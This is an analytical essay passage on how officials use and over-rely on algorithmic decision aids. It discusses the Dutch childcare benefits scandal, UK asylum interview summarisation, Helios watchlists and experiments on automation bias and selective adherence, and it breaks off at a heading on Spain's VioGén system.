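Cofone and Strandburg argue that an agent designing an algorithm may put too little effort into accuracy, or concentrate on the errors people are likely to blame it for. Disclosure could expose these choices, so when someone asks for information, the agent has a motive to exaggerate the dangers of disclosure, even if some of them are real.

One such danger is gaming, in which people manipulate their details to get a result they do not deserve. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if the proxy is loose enough to manipulate, the disclosure concerns something people can change, changing it is easy enough to be worthwhile, and the change improves their result without making them more deserving. An applicant cannot change her age or the designer's choice of training data, so an agency could disclose how the software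 uses either.

Trade secrecy is supposed to encourage innovation by stopping competitors from copying a product that was expensive to develop. Cofone and Strandburg think this is a poor reason for secrecy when an agency commissions a custom system, because the price can cover the cost of development. The argument is stronger for a product sold to many customers. Even then, they would require the company to disclose how often the system makes each type of error, and for which groups, since a competitor could not copy the software from these figures.

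Error counts would reveal the disagreement in the cut-off example. The supplier's setting produces 290 false alarms and 30 misses, while the agency's would produce 50 false alarms and 90 misses. An agency that considers a miss only twice as bad as a false alarm would have good reason to question the supplier's figures, even without seeing any code. Cofone and Strandburg propose that a marked imbalance create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the supplier or agency could rebut. The presumption needs to be rebuttable because the agency's own setting is also unbalanced, even though it reflects the agency's values exactly.

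An agency that investigates only flagged cases will learn about its false alarms but not its misses, because the misses are among the people the system did not flag. Cofone and Strandburg suggest examining a sample of cases more thoroughly to estimate the correct decisions. The sample would have to include some unflagged cases for the agency to count misses.

### What expertise and contracts can settle

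Suppliers can reply that agencies hire them for knowledge the agencies lack, and for some questions this is a good answer. A company that has worked with many agencies may be much better at estimating whether a family's risk is 20% or 50%, and an agency that insisted on its own method could easily do worse. But experience with statistics does not qualify the company to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to prevent one miss. Even if it chose a better ratio than the agency would have, citizens would have had no part in the choice.

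An agency can avoid handing over that decision by writing its own goals into the contract. It could specify that a miss counts as twice as bad as a false alarm, and require the software to show the estimated risk beside each flag. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) proposes that city contracts also cover later changes, including a schedule and price for updates, conditions for returning to an earlier version, and fresh approval before the city uses a system for a new purpose. *The urban right to AI* (2026) would give cities and independent reviewers access to data, models and logs, and would name an office with the power to pause, correct or terminate a system. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* suggests requiring suppliers to deliver evidence with each release and tests that others can repeat. None of the three papers shows that such terms have improved a public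 decision.

Terms like these address the worry about suppliers' goals when the agency can state its own goals in a testable form, has staff or an outside auditor to run the test, and can afford the remedy. A right to terminate is of little use to an agency that would need £1 million to use it, unless the contract also requires the supplier to hand over the data in a usable form and help with the move. The five cities that could not build AI might still be able to test it, because comparing flags with known outcomes takes less expertise than designing a model. If an employee starts using a free tool without review, there may be no negotiated terms to enforce.

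If an agency has these powers but keeps the supplier's cut-off, the ten-to-one ratio becomes the agency's own policy, and citizens can ask the agency to explain it, though the caseworker may still see only a flag.

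## What officials do not know about the systems they use

A caseworker who sees only that software has flagged a case has to guess how much to rely on the flag. She may not know how often such flags are wrong, which records the software used, or whether its designers intended it for cases like this one.

Many gaps in the official's knowledge are harmless, such as not knowing which programming language the developers used. Acceptance through ignorance requires that she lacked a fact that would have changed how she responded to the flag.

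The remedy depends on who knows the missing fact. An agency can train its staff in what it already knows, disclose information that it or its supplier has withheld, or redesign the tool to display the fact when an official needs it. If nobody knows the fact, someone has to measure it first.

### Gaps in an official's knowledge, and what could fill them

An official may not know which cases a tool suits. Suppose developers built a benefits tool from the records of salaried employees. It may inaccurately score a self-employed taxi driver whose income changes every month, but his score would look like any other. Training can teach officials about the tool's limits if the agency knows them. Redesigning the tool to block scores for self-employed applicants would be more dependable, because officials would not have to remember what they were taught.

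If an official does not know how often a tool errs, the agency can tell her the error rates, provided it has counted the errors. She also needs some training to interpret the rates, because she can easily draw the wrong conclusion from a correct figure.

A score can also rest on data that an official would reject if she saw them. For example, an applicant may have repaid a debt last week, but the tool still uses last month's record. General training does little to help officials catch such errors, since the data differ from case to case. Disclosing the list of sources helps somewhat, but an official could spot the old debt if the screen showed each value and its date.

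Officials find it harder to learn what a tool has left out. An agency can tell staff once that a risk score ignores doctors' letters, but it cannot tell them in advance which sentence will be missing from an interview summary, because that changes each time. Training can warn them that omissions happen, but to find a particular one they need a tool designed differently or have to go back to the source.

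An official who has found a mistake may not know how to report it. If the agency has a reporting channel, training her to use it is enough; otherwise the agency has to create one. Whether she is to blame for not asking how is a separate question.

### How likely a flagged claim is to be wrongful

A hypothetical agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 2% are wrongful. Its tool catches 80% of the wrongful claims and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

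| | Wrongful claims | Proper claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flagged claims are wrongful. An official who knows only that the tool "catches 80%" may treat every flag as probable guilt, and she would be wrong about roughly three in four of the people flagged. She has confused the share of wrongful claims that the tool flags (80%) with the share of flagged claims that are wrongful (about 25%). These shares differ so much because proper claims outnumber wrongful ones by 49 to one, so even a small rate of false alarms produces many of them.

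In general, if π is the share of all claims that are wrongful, s the share of those that the tool catches, and f the share of proper claims that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Catching more wrongful claims would hardly change the share of flags that are correct. Even if the tool caught all 200, that share would rise only to 29%. Reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% of proper claims would raise it to 62%. The share also depends on how common wrongful claims are, so an official who moves to an office where 10% of claims are wrongful should expect 64% of the same tool's flags to be correct.

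The flag is still useful. A flagged claim has a 25% chance of being wrongful, compared with 2% for claims overall and about 0.4% for unflagged claims. An official who understands these figures has good reason to look at a flagged claim first, but no reason to presume that the claimant has done anything wrong.

Telling her only the tool's overall accuracy would not give her this understanding. The tool classifies 94.7% of claims correctly, but a tool that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly. It would be more useful to state beside each flag that about one in four flagged claims turns out to be wrongful.

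The agency needs reliable data on outcomes to write that sentence. Suppose officials presume guilt and wrongly confirm half of the 490 false alarms, perhaps because claimants cannot find old receipts. The agency's records will then list 405 of the 650 flagged claims, or 62%, as wrongful. That figure will appear to justify presuming guilt, even though the presumption itself inflated it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

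Toeslagen, a division of the Dutch tax authority, pays a benefit that covers part of the cost of formal childcare, and reclaims overpayments. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, investigated the use of applicants' nationality. From April 2013 to November 2019, Toeslagen used a risk model to choose which new applications, and which changes to existing ones, its staff should check by hand.

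The state secretary for finance explained the model to parliament in the letter *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Toeslagen staff had built it from past applications that officials had found to be correct or incorrect. The software searched for features that were more common among the incorrect ones, such as a long distance between a family's home and the childcare provider. The better a feature separated correct applications from incorrect ones, the more weight it had in the model.

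Each month, before payments went out, the model gave every application a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as staffing allowed. The score estimated the risk that an application contained an error, deliberate or not, so even a score near 1 did not mean that the parent had probably committed fraud.

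One feature was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score by an amount that depended on the other features. Toeslagen had included this feature partly because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians and partly because its staff had found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality. The deputy national ombudsman raised doubts about the feature in 2013. Toeslagen removed it from the childcare model in October 2018, after it had lost most of its predictive value.

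Accounts differ on how the tax authority treated people with two nationalities. According to the letter, the model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, whatever other passport they held. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that in May 2018 the authority still held dual-nationality records on 1.4 million people that it should have deleted in 2014, and that these records affected people's chances of receiving the benefit.

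Both accounts could be right if officials used nationality outside the model. NL Times also relayed press reports of an employee who kept parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet, and of a daycare centre where half the parents had lost the benefit, almost all of them of foreign origin. In 2017, the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use second nationality to select cases.

The official who received a high-risk file did not know its score or why the model had selected it. She compared the application with the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if she found something wrong. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes the scandal as involving reliance on an algorithmic decision aid. The official could not have deferred to a score she never saw, so the simplest form of automation bias does not describe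 her situation. She may still have assumed that any file she received had something wrong with it.

There is a sensible reason to hide the score from officials, because they may look harder for grounds to refuse if they see 0.95. But Toeslagen also hid the reasons for the score, so officials could not object that nationality had helped to put a family under scrutiny, or explain this to a parent who asked.

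The checks delayed payments to families. New applicants waited a month and sometimes several, which could leave them in financial difficulty. Parents who already received the benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase. If a parent did not send a document, or Toeslagen failed to record it properly, the official wrongly reduced the benefit. Toeslagen applied the law so strictly that a small mistake could lead to a demand for a large repayment.

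Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) reports that the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and that parents who asked what was wrong with their application, or which evidence was missing, often received no answer. The official's ignorance explains why she could not tell a parent how the model had chosen the file, but not why the authority would not say which document was missing, since its staff could have found that out from the file.

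Toeslagen found that the thousand highest-scoring childcare applications came disproportionately from people who lived in cities, lacked Dutch nationality, had a household income below €20,000 or had no partner. The Ministerie van Financiën attributes part of this to people on low incomes receiving the largest benefits, but does not rule out bias. An official might have suspected the pattern from her own files but could not have confirmed it without figures for all applicants.

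Her managers did not have a clear picture either. The letter concedes that Toeslagen evaluated how the model worked technically and what it yielded, but did not reflect enough on its purpose and overall results until the end of 2019. Better training for caseworkers would not have been enough, because nobody had yet assembled the facts to teach them.

The model may also have learned from officials' mistakes. After staff checked the applications that the model had selected, Toeslagen used them as new examples of correct and incorrect applications. If staff had marked some as incorrect only because a document had gone missing, the model would have treated similar families as riskier. Wrongly confirmed flags have a similar effect in the invented agency, where they raise the recorded share to 62%. The size of the effect at Toeslagen is unknown, and staff also checked some randomly chosen applications,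 which would have weakened it.

A parliamentary inquiry found institutional bias and concluded that the authorities had hidden information or misled parliament, according to a press article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, judged the model's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

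The regulator imposed a further fine of €3.7 million in April 2022 for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters (Dutch News, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022). According to the article in the AI Incident Database, being on this blacklist raised a person's risk score in the childcare system. If so, an official checking a file would not have known that she had received it partly because the person was on the blacklist.

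Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) describes a later investigation in which the regulator questioned whether the tax authority's current algorithms comply with data protection law. The tax authority considers it an exaggeration to call them unlawful.

### Summaries of asylum interviews in the UK

A Dutch official has the whole application in front of her even if she does not know why she has the file, but an official who reads a summary may not know what the file contains. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) to condense the transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search (APS), finds and summarises official information about claimants' countries.

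Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) reports that both tools use GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. It dates the full introduction of APS to July 2025 and of ACS to April 2026. Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told parliament on 20 April that the Home Office had not yet rolled out ACS (*Asylum*), so ACS may have come into general use only late that month.

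The Home Office tried out ACS in two casework units in 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group. This was a saving of 32%, which implies that a review took about 49 minutes instead of 72. The caseworkers logged their own times, and the Home Office did not choose the two units to be representative of the others.

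Technical specialists checked all the summaries before any caseworker saw them and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or lacked information. Quality reviewers later found similar shares of sound decisions in both groups. According to the evaluation, ACS did not affect the quality of decisions, but the evaluation could not show how caseworkers respond to faulty summaries, because the specialists had removed them.

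The Home Office also asked caseworkers whether they relied too heavily on the tool. None of the 11 people it interviewed after the second phase felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because if a summary left out a fact and the caseworker never read it elsewhere, she could not tell whether the omission affected her decision.

Since the rollout, most summaries have reached caseworkers without a specialist's check. Home Office specialists examined 203 summaries between April and July 2026. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed the initial assessment, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second stage failed there too. Those 30 are 15% of the 203. If the specialists chose the sample at random, probably between 10% and 20% of all summaries would fail at both stages.

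The Open Rights Group treats these figures as higher error rates than the 9% in the pilot. The summaries may have become worse, but the specialists may also have used different standards. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) examines the Home Office's answers to freedom of information requests. A summary now fails if the specialists find it unhelpful for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score on this does not by itself make it fail. The published rates could therefore miss some serious omissions.

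The Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. That share is based on an estimate of about 70,000 summaries, calculated from the Home Office's average caseload because the department has not published the total. A random sample of 203 would be large enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, however many summaries there were. The small share matters more for the people whose summaries the specialists did not check, because their caseworker is the only person likely to notice a mistake.

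A caseworker who reads a summary will find an omission harder to notice than a false statement. Suppose a claimant says on page 31 of the transcript that a week after he fled, the police arrested his brother. If the summary says they arrested his sister, the caseworker may notice that this conflicts with another document. If the summary leaves out the arrest, it still reads like a complete account and gives her no reason to look further.

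Checking for omissions also takes longer. She can confirm that the police arrested someone by finding one passage, but to make sure that the summary has left out nothing important, she has to read the whole transcript, which is the work the summary was meant to shorten. The designers wanted to keep the tool simple, so the summaries in the pilot did not show where in the transcript their information came from. References would have made false statements easier to check, but they would have led her only to passages that the summary already covered.

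The Home Office says that caseworkers cannot use the tools in isolation and that trained staff make the decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). A caseworker who already knows the transcript may use the summary only as a reminder, as some did in the pilot, and could remember the arrest. But Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes saved came from time spent on transcripts. If caseworkers save time by reading less of the interview, they have fewer chances to notice what the summary omits.

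The claimant would be most likely to notice an omission from the summary. He may correct the record of his interview, but he does not see the summary, and the Home Office does not specifically tell claimants that it has used AI. To help find omissions, the Home Office could show him the summary before the decision, have caseworkers read the transcript first, or mark the passages that the summary does not use. Its evaluation tested none of these changes, and the last two would use up some of the time saved.

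Training caseworkers to distrust summaries would be less precise, because it would not tell them which ones to distrust. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, but Illingworth found that the inbox received only seven reports in four months. So few reports probably do not mean the summaries were good, since 45 of the 203 that specialists examined failed their first check.

### Border officers and the Helios watchlists

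A similar lack of reports concealed errors in Helios, the border watchlist system over which the ICO reprimanded the Home Office in November 2026. The case shows how wrong information can remain in use when staff may not know how to report it. It does not show anyone accepting a recommendation, because Helios is a data system and does not recommend decisions.

Training alone could not have solved the problem, because for the first year there was no dedicated channel to teach officers about. Officers also needed a way to identify a faulty record. The form that the Home Office later introduced lets them do this with a reference number, according to Biometric Update.

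The uncorrected records led officers to wrongly stop people for extra checks. None of these people complained to the Home Office, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and the ICO thought this might be because the Home Office had never told them the real reason they were stopped. A traveller who knew could have pointed out the mistake, but an officer looking at the same entry might have had no reason to doubt it.

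## Automation bias and selective adherence in experiments

An official can accept a wrong recommendation even when the evidence against it is in front of her. Psychologists studied this tendency, called automation bias, in pilots and medical staff long before public agencies began to use machine learning.

### Why people stop searching

According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, earlier research suggests that automation bias occurs because people believe the machine is better at the task than they are and because they avoid hard mental work when they can. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick described the bias in 2000 as a "short cut that prematurely shuts down situation assessment". Someone who already has an answer on her screen can stop searching at any time, instead of having to continue until she finds one.

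Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) give more weight to attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and concluded that automation bias results from how people divide their limited attention. People were especially likely to skip an independent check when they had a lot to think about. A caseworker who would check a flag carefully on a quiet morning might therefore accept it unchecked when she is dealing with three cases at once.

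Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem because a tool did not flag it. In the invented agency with 10,000 claims, the tool wrongly flags 490 proper claims and misses 40 wrongful ones. An official makes an error of commission if she refuses a proper claim because it was flagged, and an error of omission if she pays a wrongful claim because it was not. Errors of omission are harder to catch, because she would have to search 9,350 unflagged claims to find the 40.

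Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues demonstrated both kinds of error in laboratory experiments around 2000. They gave participants automated aids that sometimes disagreed with other indicators, so anyone who relied on the aid had to disregard contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review by an international group of experts, reports that people in aviation and monitoring tasks overlooked problems that the automation had not flagged and acted on its wrong advice. But an official who receives a risk score for the first time may react differently from pilots, who use automation every day and have good reason to trust it.

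### The Dutch school board experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether automation bias extends to public administration. Participants imagined they were on the board of a secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. They chose which teacher had to leave. Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens can face such decisions.

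For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well she would perform. The researchers told everyone the score was 95% accurate. They told a random half of the participants that a machine learning algorithm had produced it, and the other half that consultants had.

The scores were always 4, 6 and 8. The teacher who scored 4 had a positive or mixed written evaluation, while a teacher with a better score had the negative one. Participants therefore had to choose between the score and the personnel officer's opinion. The researchers counted them as following the score if they dismissed the teacher with the 4. They modelled the scenario on the case of Sarah Wysocki, a well-regarded American teacher whose employer fired her because of an algorithmic score.

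| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58 to 1.58) |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75 to 1.80) |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34 to 0.83) |

The odds of following a score are the share of people who follow it divided by the share who don't. An odds ratio above 1 means that participants followed the algorithm's score more often than the consultants' score, as expected under automation bias. Neither group of citizens showed a clear difference, and the civil servants followed the algorithm's score less often than the consultants'.

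When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc combined the two groups of citizens, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the consultants. The confidence interval for the combined odds ratio runs from 0.77 to 1.48. If 10.5% of people follow a consultant, this range means that between about 8% and 15% would follow an algorithm. A large preference for algorithms is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

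The civil servants answered the survey weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. A third mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the scandal had made civil servants wary of algorithms. This is plausible, but they had no results from civil servants before the scandal for comparison.

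### What a comparison with human experts can show

These experiments test whether people follow an algorithm more than they follow a human expert, not whether they follow it too much. If 60% of participants had followed the algorithm and 60% the consultants, the researchers would still have found no automation bias, even though most people in both groups would have ignored the personnel officer. The comparison is useful because it separates deference to machines from deference to any expert who gives a score. But when an official defers to a wrong score, the applicant is no better off because the official would have deferred to a consultant too.

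To measure overreliance, researchers have to know which advice is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. The school board task has no correct answer, because the teachers are fictional. The roughly nine in ten citizens who did not follow the score may have used good judgement. But they had read that the score was 95% accurate, so someone who took that figure seriously could call this underreliance.

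The contrary evidence was also easy to notice, because it appeared in the same table as the score and participants did not have to search for it. They also made only one decision, rather than working through a queue of cases. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about people who stop searching, and none about errors of omission. They do show that people will not automatically follow a score when they can easily see a reason to doubt it. About 80% of the citizens who saw the algorithm's score dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead.

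Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference may still be a problem in government. Few of the citizens in their experiments knew that public bodies used algorithms, and officials who work for years with a system that performs well may come to trust it as pilots trust theirs. They recommend experiments in which people use the same system repeatedly.

### Advice that matches a stereotype

People may also follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype or an existing belief, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. A decision-maker who does this may still reject many recommendations, so her overall follow rate can look acceptable even though she protects some people less than others from wrong scores.

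To test this in the March 2020 study, the researchers gave the teacher who scored 4 a typical Dutch surname for about half the participants. For the others, her surname was El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The researchers analysed the answers of the 792 participants of Dutch descent. Of those who saw the Dutch name, 8.6% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, compared with 12.3% of those who saw the Moroccan name. If this gap held in practice, about four more of every 100 low-scoring teachers with Moroccan names would lose their jobs because of their names.

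The statistical evidence for the gap is not strong. The odds ratio was 1.50, with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 2.40, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The test is legitimate because the researchers had registered that prediction in advance, but the result needs replication.

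When they repeated the experiment with civil servants, the gap reversed.

| Participants of Dutch descent | Source of the score | Followed it for a Dutch name | Followed it for a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 792 citizens | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| 792 citizens | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| 1,203 civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| 1,203 civil servants | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

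Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected algorithms to make selective adherence worse, because a score that looks neutral could help people justify a prejudice. Among the citizens, however, the gap between the names was larger when consultants produced the score (6.7 percentage points) than when the algorithm did (one point). The difference between these gaps was not statistically significant, so the researchers report a single effect for both sources. They concede that the sample was small for this comparison. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of selective adherence to advice in general than to algorithmic advice in particular.

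Experiments in the United States by Green and Chen, summarised by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, provide better evidence about algorithms. Members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and they followed an algorithm's risk score more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Green and Chen did not include a human expert for comparison, but that matters less here because the concern is whether people treat the same score differently for black and white defendants.

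The civil servants may have favoured the Moroccan-Dutch teacher because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination, the explanation Alon-Barkat and Busuioc prefer. They may also have wanted to appear fair, since a panel linked to the government had invited them to take part. Professional training could also explain the result, but the researchers doubt it because other studies have found discrimination by trained officials. The two groups differed in both occupation and timing, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

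### When correcting the machine takes effort

Participants in the Dutch experiments could reject the score as easily as follow it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) made rejection slightly harder. In its experiment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, 2,784 people in the United States checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had actually prepared the figures and knew which were wrong.

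Half the participants could just mark a figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the correct one. Those who had to enter it made fewer corrections and accepted more of the wrong figures. Home Office caseworkers face a similar but larger burden in the paperwork required to reject an IPIC recommendation, whereas participants only had to find and type a number.

The extra work did not reduce overall accuracy. Participants who had to enter the correct figure handled 68% of figures correctly, compared with 66% for the other participants, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI. People who had to do more to reject a figure accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, which offset those errors. An agency that requires written reasons for an override could face the same trade-off. Whether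 the requirement helps depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as does the choice of cut-off for a flag.

Beck and colleagues also tried to make participants more careful. Half of them saw three wrong figures first, which might have taught them to distrust the AI. They were no better at catching later errors than people whose first three figures were all correct, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the early errors. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% also made no clear difference, but it was small and most people had little chance of winning it.

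The participants' understanding made a much larger difference. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for counting emissions, they caught only 31%, even though every screen showed a summary of the rules. Lack of effort alone is unlikely to explain the low figure, because participants who checked carefully enough to spot swapped digits still missed most of the conceptual errors.

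The participants were paid crowdworkers with no stake in the emissions figures. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this matters. It compares studies of people who worked with AI recommendations, and most of those that found automation bias used crowdworkers or gave experts a task unlike their own work. When experts did a task close to their real job, the studies found much weaker automation bias or none.

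The survey's comparison covers few studies, and its counts don't add up, partly because it lists one study twice. Many of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a present fact, so the type of task may explain some of the difference. Most of the experts who did realistic tasks worked in medicine. An official with a stake in her decisions may well check more carefully than a crowdworker, but she may also have a backlog, which experiments rarely reproduce.

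### Caseworkers, cadets and court cases

The recent experiment that most closely resembles work in a benefits office tested chatbot suggestions. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for public programmes. The caseworkers do not decide claims, but they use many of the same rules as the officials who do. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, based partly on mistakes that government staff had made in real cases.

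A control group of 31 caseworkers received no suggestions and answered 49% of the questions correctly. The other 94 saw a suggested answer beside each question. The researchers wrote these suggestions in advance and varied their accuracy between groups. Caseworkers who saw the least accurate suggestions (53% to 73% correct) scored eight percentage points higher than the control group, and those who saw the most accurate (96% to 100% correct) scored 27 points higher.

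Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they reduced caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds, a reduction that would lower 75% accuracy to 25%. These are errors of commission by people who would often have known the answer without a suggestion. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that language models make such errors more likely because their fluent explanations make their answers more credible.

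The same caseworkers also rejected good advice. Those with the most accurate suggestions averaged about 76%, although they would have scored at least 96% by accepting every suggestion. On hard questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct answered only 65% correctly, compared with 22% in the control group. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". Because the caseworkers could not tell correct suggestions from wrong ones, warning them to be more sceptical could backfire. Most suggestions from an accurate tool are correct, so they might reject a few more wrong suggestions but a larger number of correct ones.

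*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with ordinary Americans and found the cadets less susceptible to automation bias. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy tasks, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so the difference is probably real. Its cause is less clear, because the academy both selects and trains its cadets.

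Some people who accept wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it. Suppose that 30 of 100 reviewers accept a wrong recommendation, but 20 of 100 others make the same mistake without a recommendation. In that case, the advice misled about ten of the 30. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) corrects for this by counting only cases in which reviewers with AI followed a wrong recommendation and reviewers without it got the answer right. In its study of default judgments, which are court rulings against people who have not responded to a claim, reviewers with AI followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them. They gained more from correct recommendations than they lost through overreliance, and generally performed better than either the AI or the reviewers without it.

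An agency's overall results could stay the same after it adopts a tool, even though it treats some people worse than before. If a wrong suggestion changes a caseworker's mind about a case she would have decided correctly by herself, the applicant has reason to complain, even if the tool helped more people than it harmed. An agency can't tell from average accuracy how many such applicants there are. To estimate that number, it needs a comparison group of caseworkers who work without the tool.

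### Whether automation bias is a kind of ignorance

Loi and Spielkamp classify automation bias as acceptance through ignorance when the person would not use the tool if she knew she had this bias. She may know the tool's error rate and which data it uses without realizing that she has stopped checking its answers.

If this is the whole explanation, an official who learns about her habit should lose it. Researchers could test this directly by warning a random half of participants about automation bias and then giving everyone the same wrong advice. None of the experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, Beck and colleagues or Gosciak and colleagues included such a warning, so their evidence on this point is indirect.

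Some of the experimental evidence supports the classification. The Dutch civil servants, many of whom knew how badly an algorithm had worked at the tax authority, followed the algorithm less than the consultants did. In the emissions experiment, participants with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than the sceptics did. Both results suggest that people check more when they expect a machine to fail. Neither shows that people check more when they are aware of their own habits, and the sceptics may have differed from the enthusiasts in other ways.

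The effects of effort and workload fit the classification less well. Participants who had to enter a correct figure accepted more wrong ones, although they knew no less than the others about the AI or about themselves. Knowing about automation bias also does not give a busy official more attention for each case. For example, an official might learn in a course on automation bias that one in ten of her tool's recommendations is wrong. The next afternoon, with 12 cases left, she might still accept all 12 recommendations without opening the files, knowing that she is skipping the checks and that at least one recommendation is probably wrong.

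By Loi and Spielkamp's definition, she is not acting through ignorance, because she knows what influences her and relies on the tool anyway. If her manager set a target that she can meet only by skipping the checks, this is induced acceptance. If she had enough time and wanted to go home, her reliance on the tool is neither, because nobody made checking too hard for her and knowing more would not have changed her mind. Automation bias is therefore better understood as a pattern of behaviour with several possible causes, including ignorance.

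Selective adherence fits the idea of ignorance more closely, at least when the official does not intend to discriminate. She may believe that she treats every score alike, and she is unlikely to learn otherwise from her own cases. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc needed almost 800 participants to find a gap of four percentage points, and even then the result was uncertain. An official who handles a few dozen such cases a year could not detect a gap of that size. Her agency might detect it by combining the decisions of many officials and comparing how often they followed the same score for different groups.

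## How often officials override recommendations in practice

An agency can easily count how often its officials accept a tool's recommendations, but it cannot tell from this follow rate whether they catch the tool's errors. Suppose a tool recommends one of two actions in each of 1,000 cases and is right in 900. Three officials each follow 950 recommendations and override 50.

| How the official chooses her 50 overrides | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overridden | Correct decisions | Overreliance |
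|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only errors | 50 | 0 | 950 | 50% |
| Overrides at random | 5 | 45 | 860 | 95% |
| Overrides only correct recommendations | 0 | 50 | 850 | 100% |

All three have a follow rate of 95%. An official who accepted every recommendation would make 900 correct decisions, so overriding 50 of them helps only if more than 25 of the overrides are right. If one kind of error does more harm than the other, the break-even point changes.

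A follow rate is more useful when the tool's error rate is also known. An official who overrides 50 recommendations cannot catch more than 50 errors, so if the tool makes 100 errors, her overreliance is at least 50%. If the tool makes only 20, she may have caught all of them or none.

An official can also follow most recommendations because she already agrees with them. If she would have chosen the recommended action in 930 of the 1,000 cases anyway, the tool may have changed as few as 20 of her decisions.

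### VioGén in Spain

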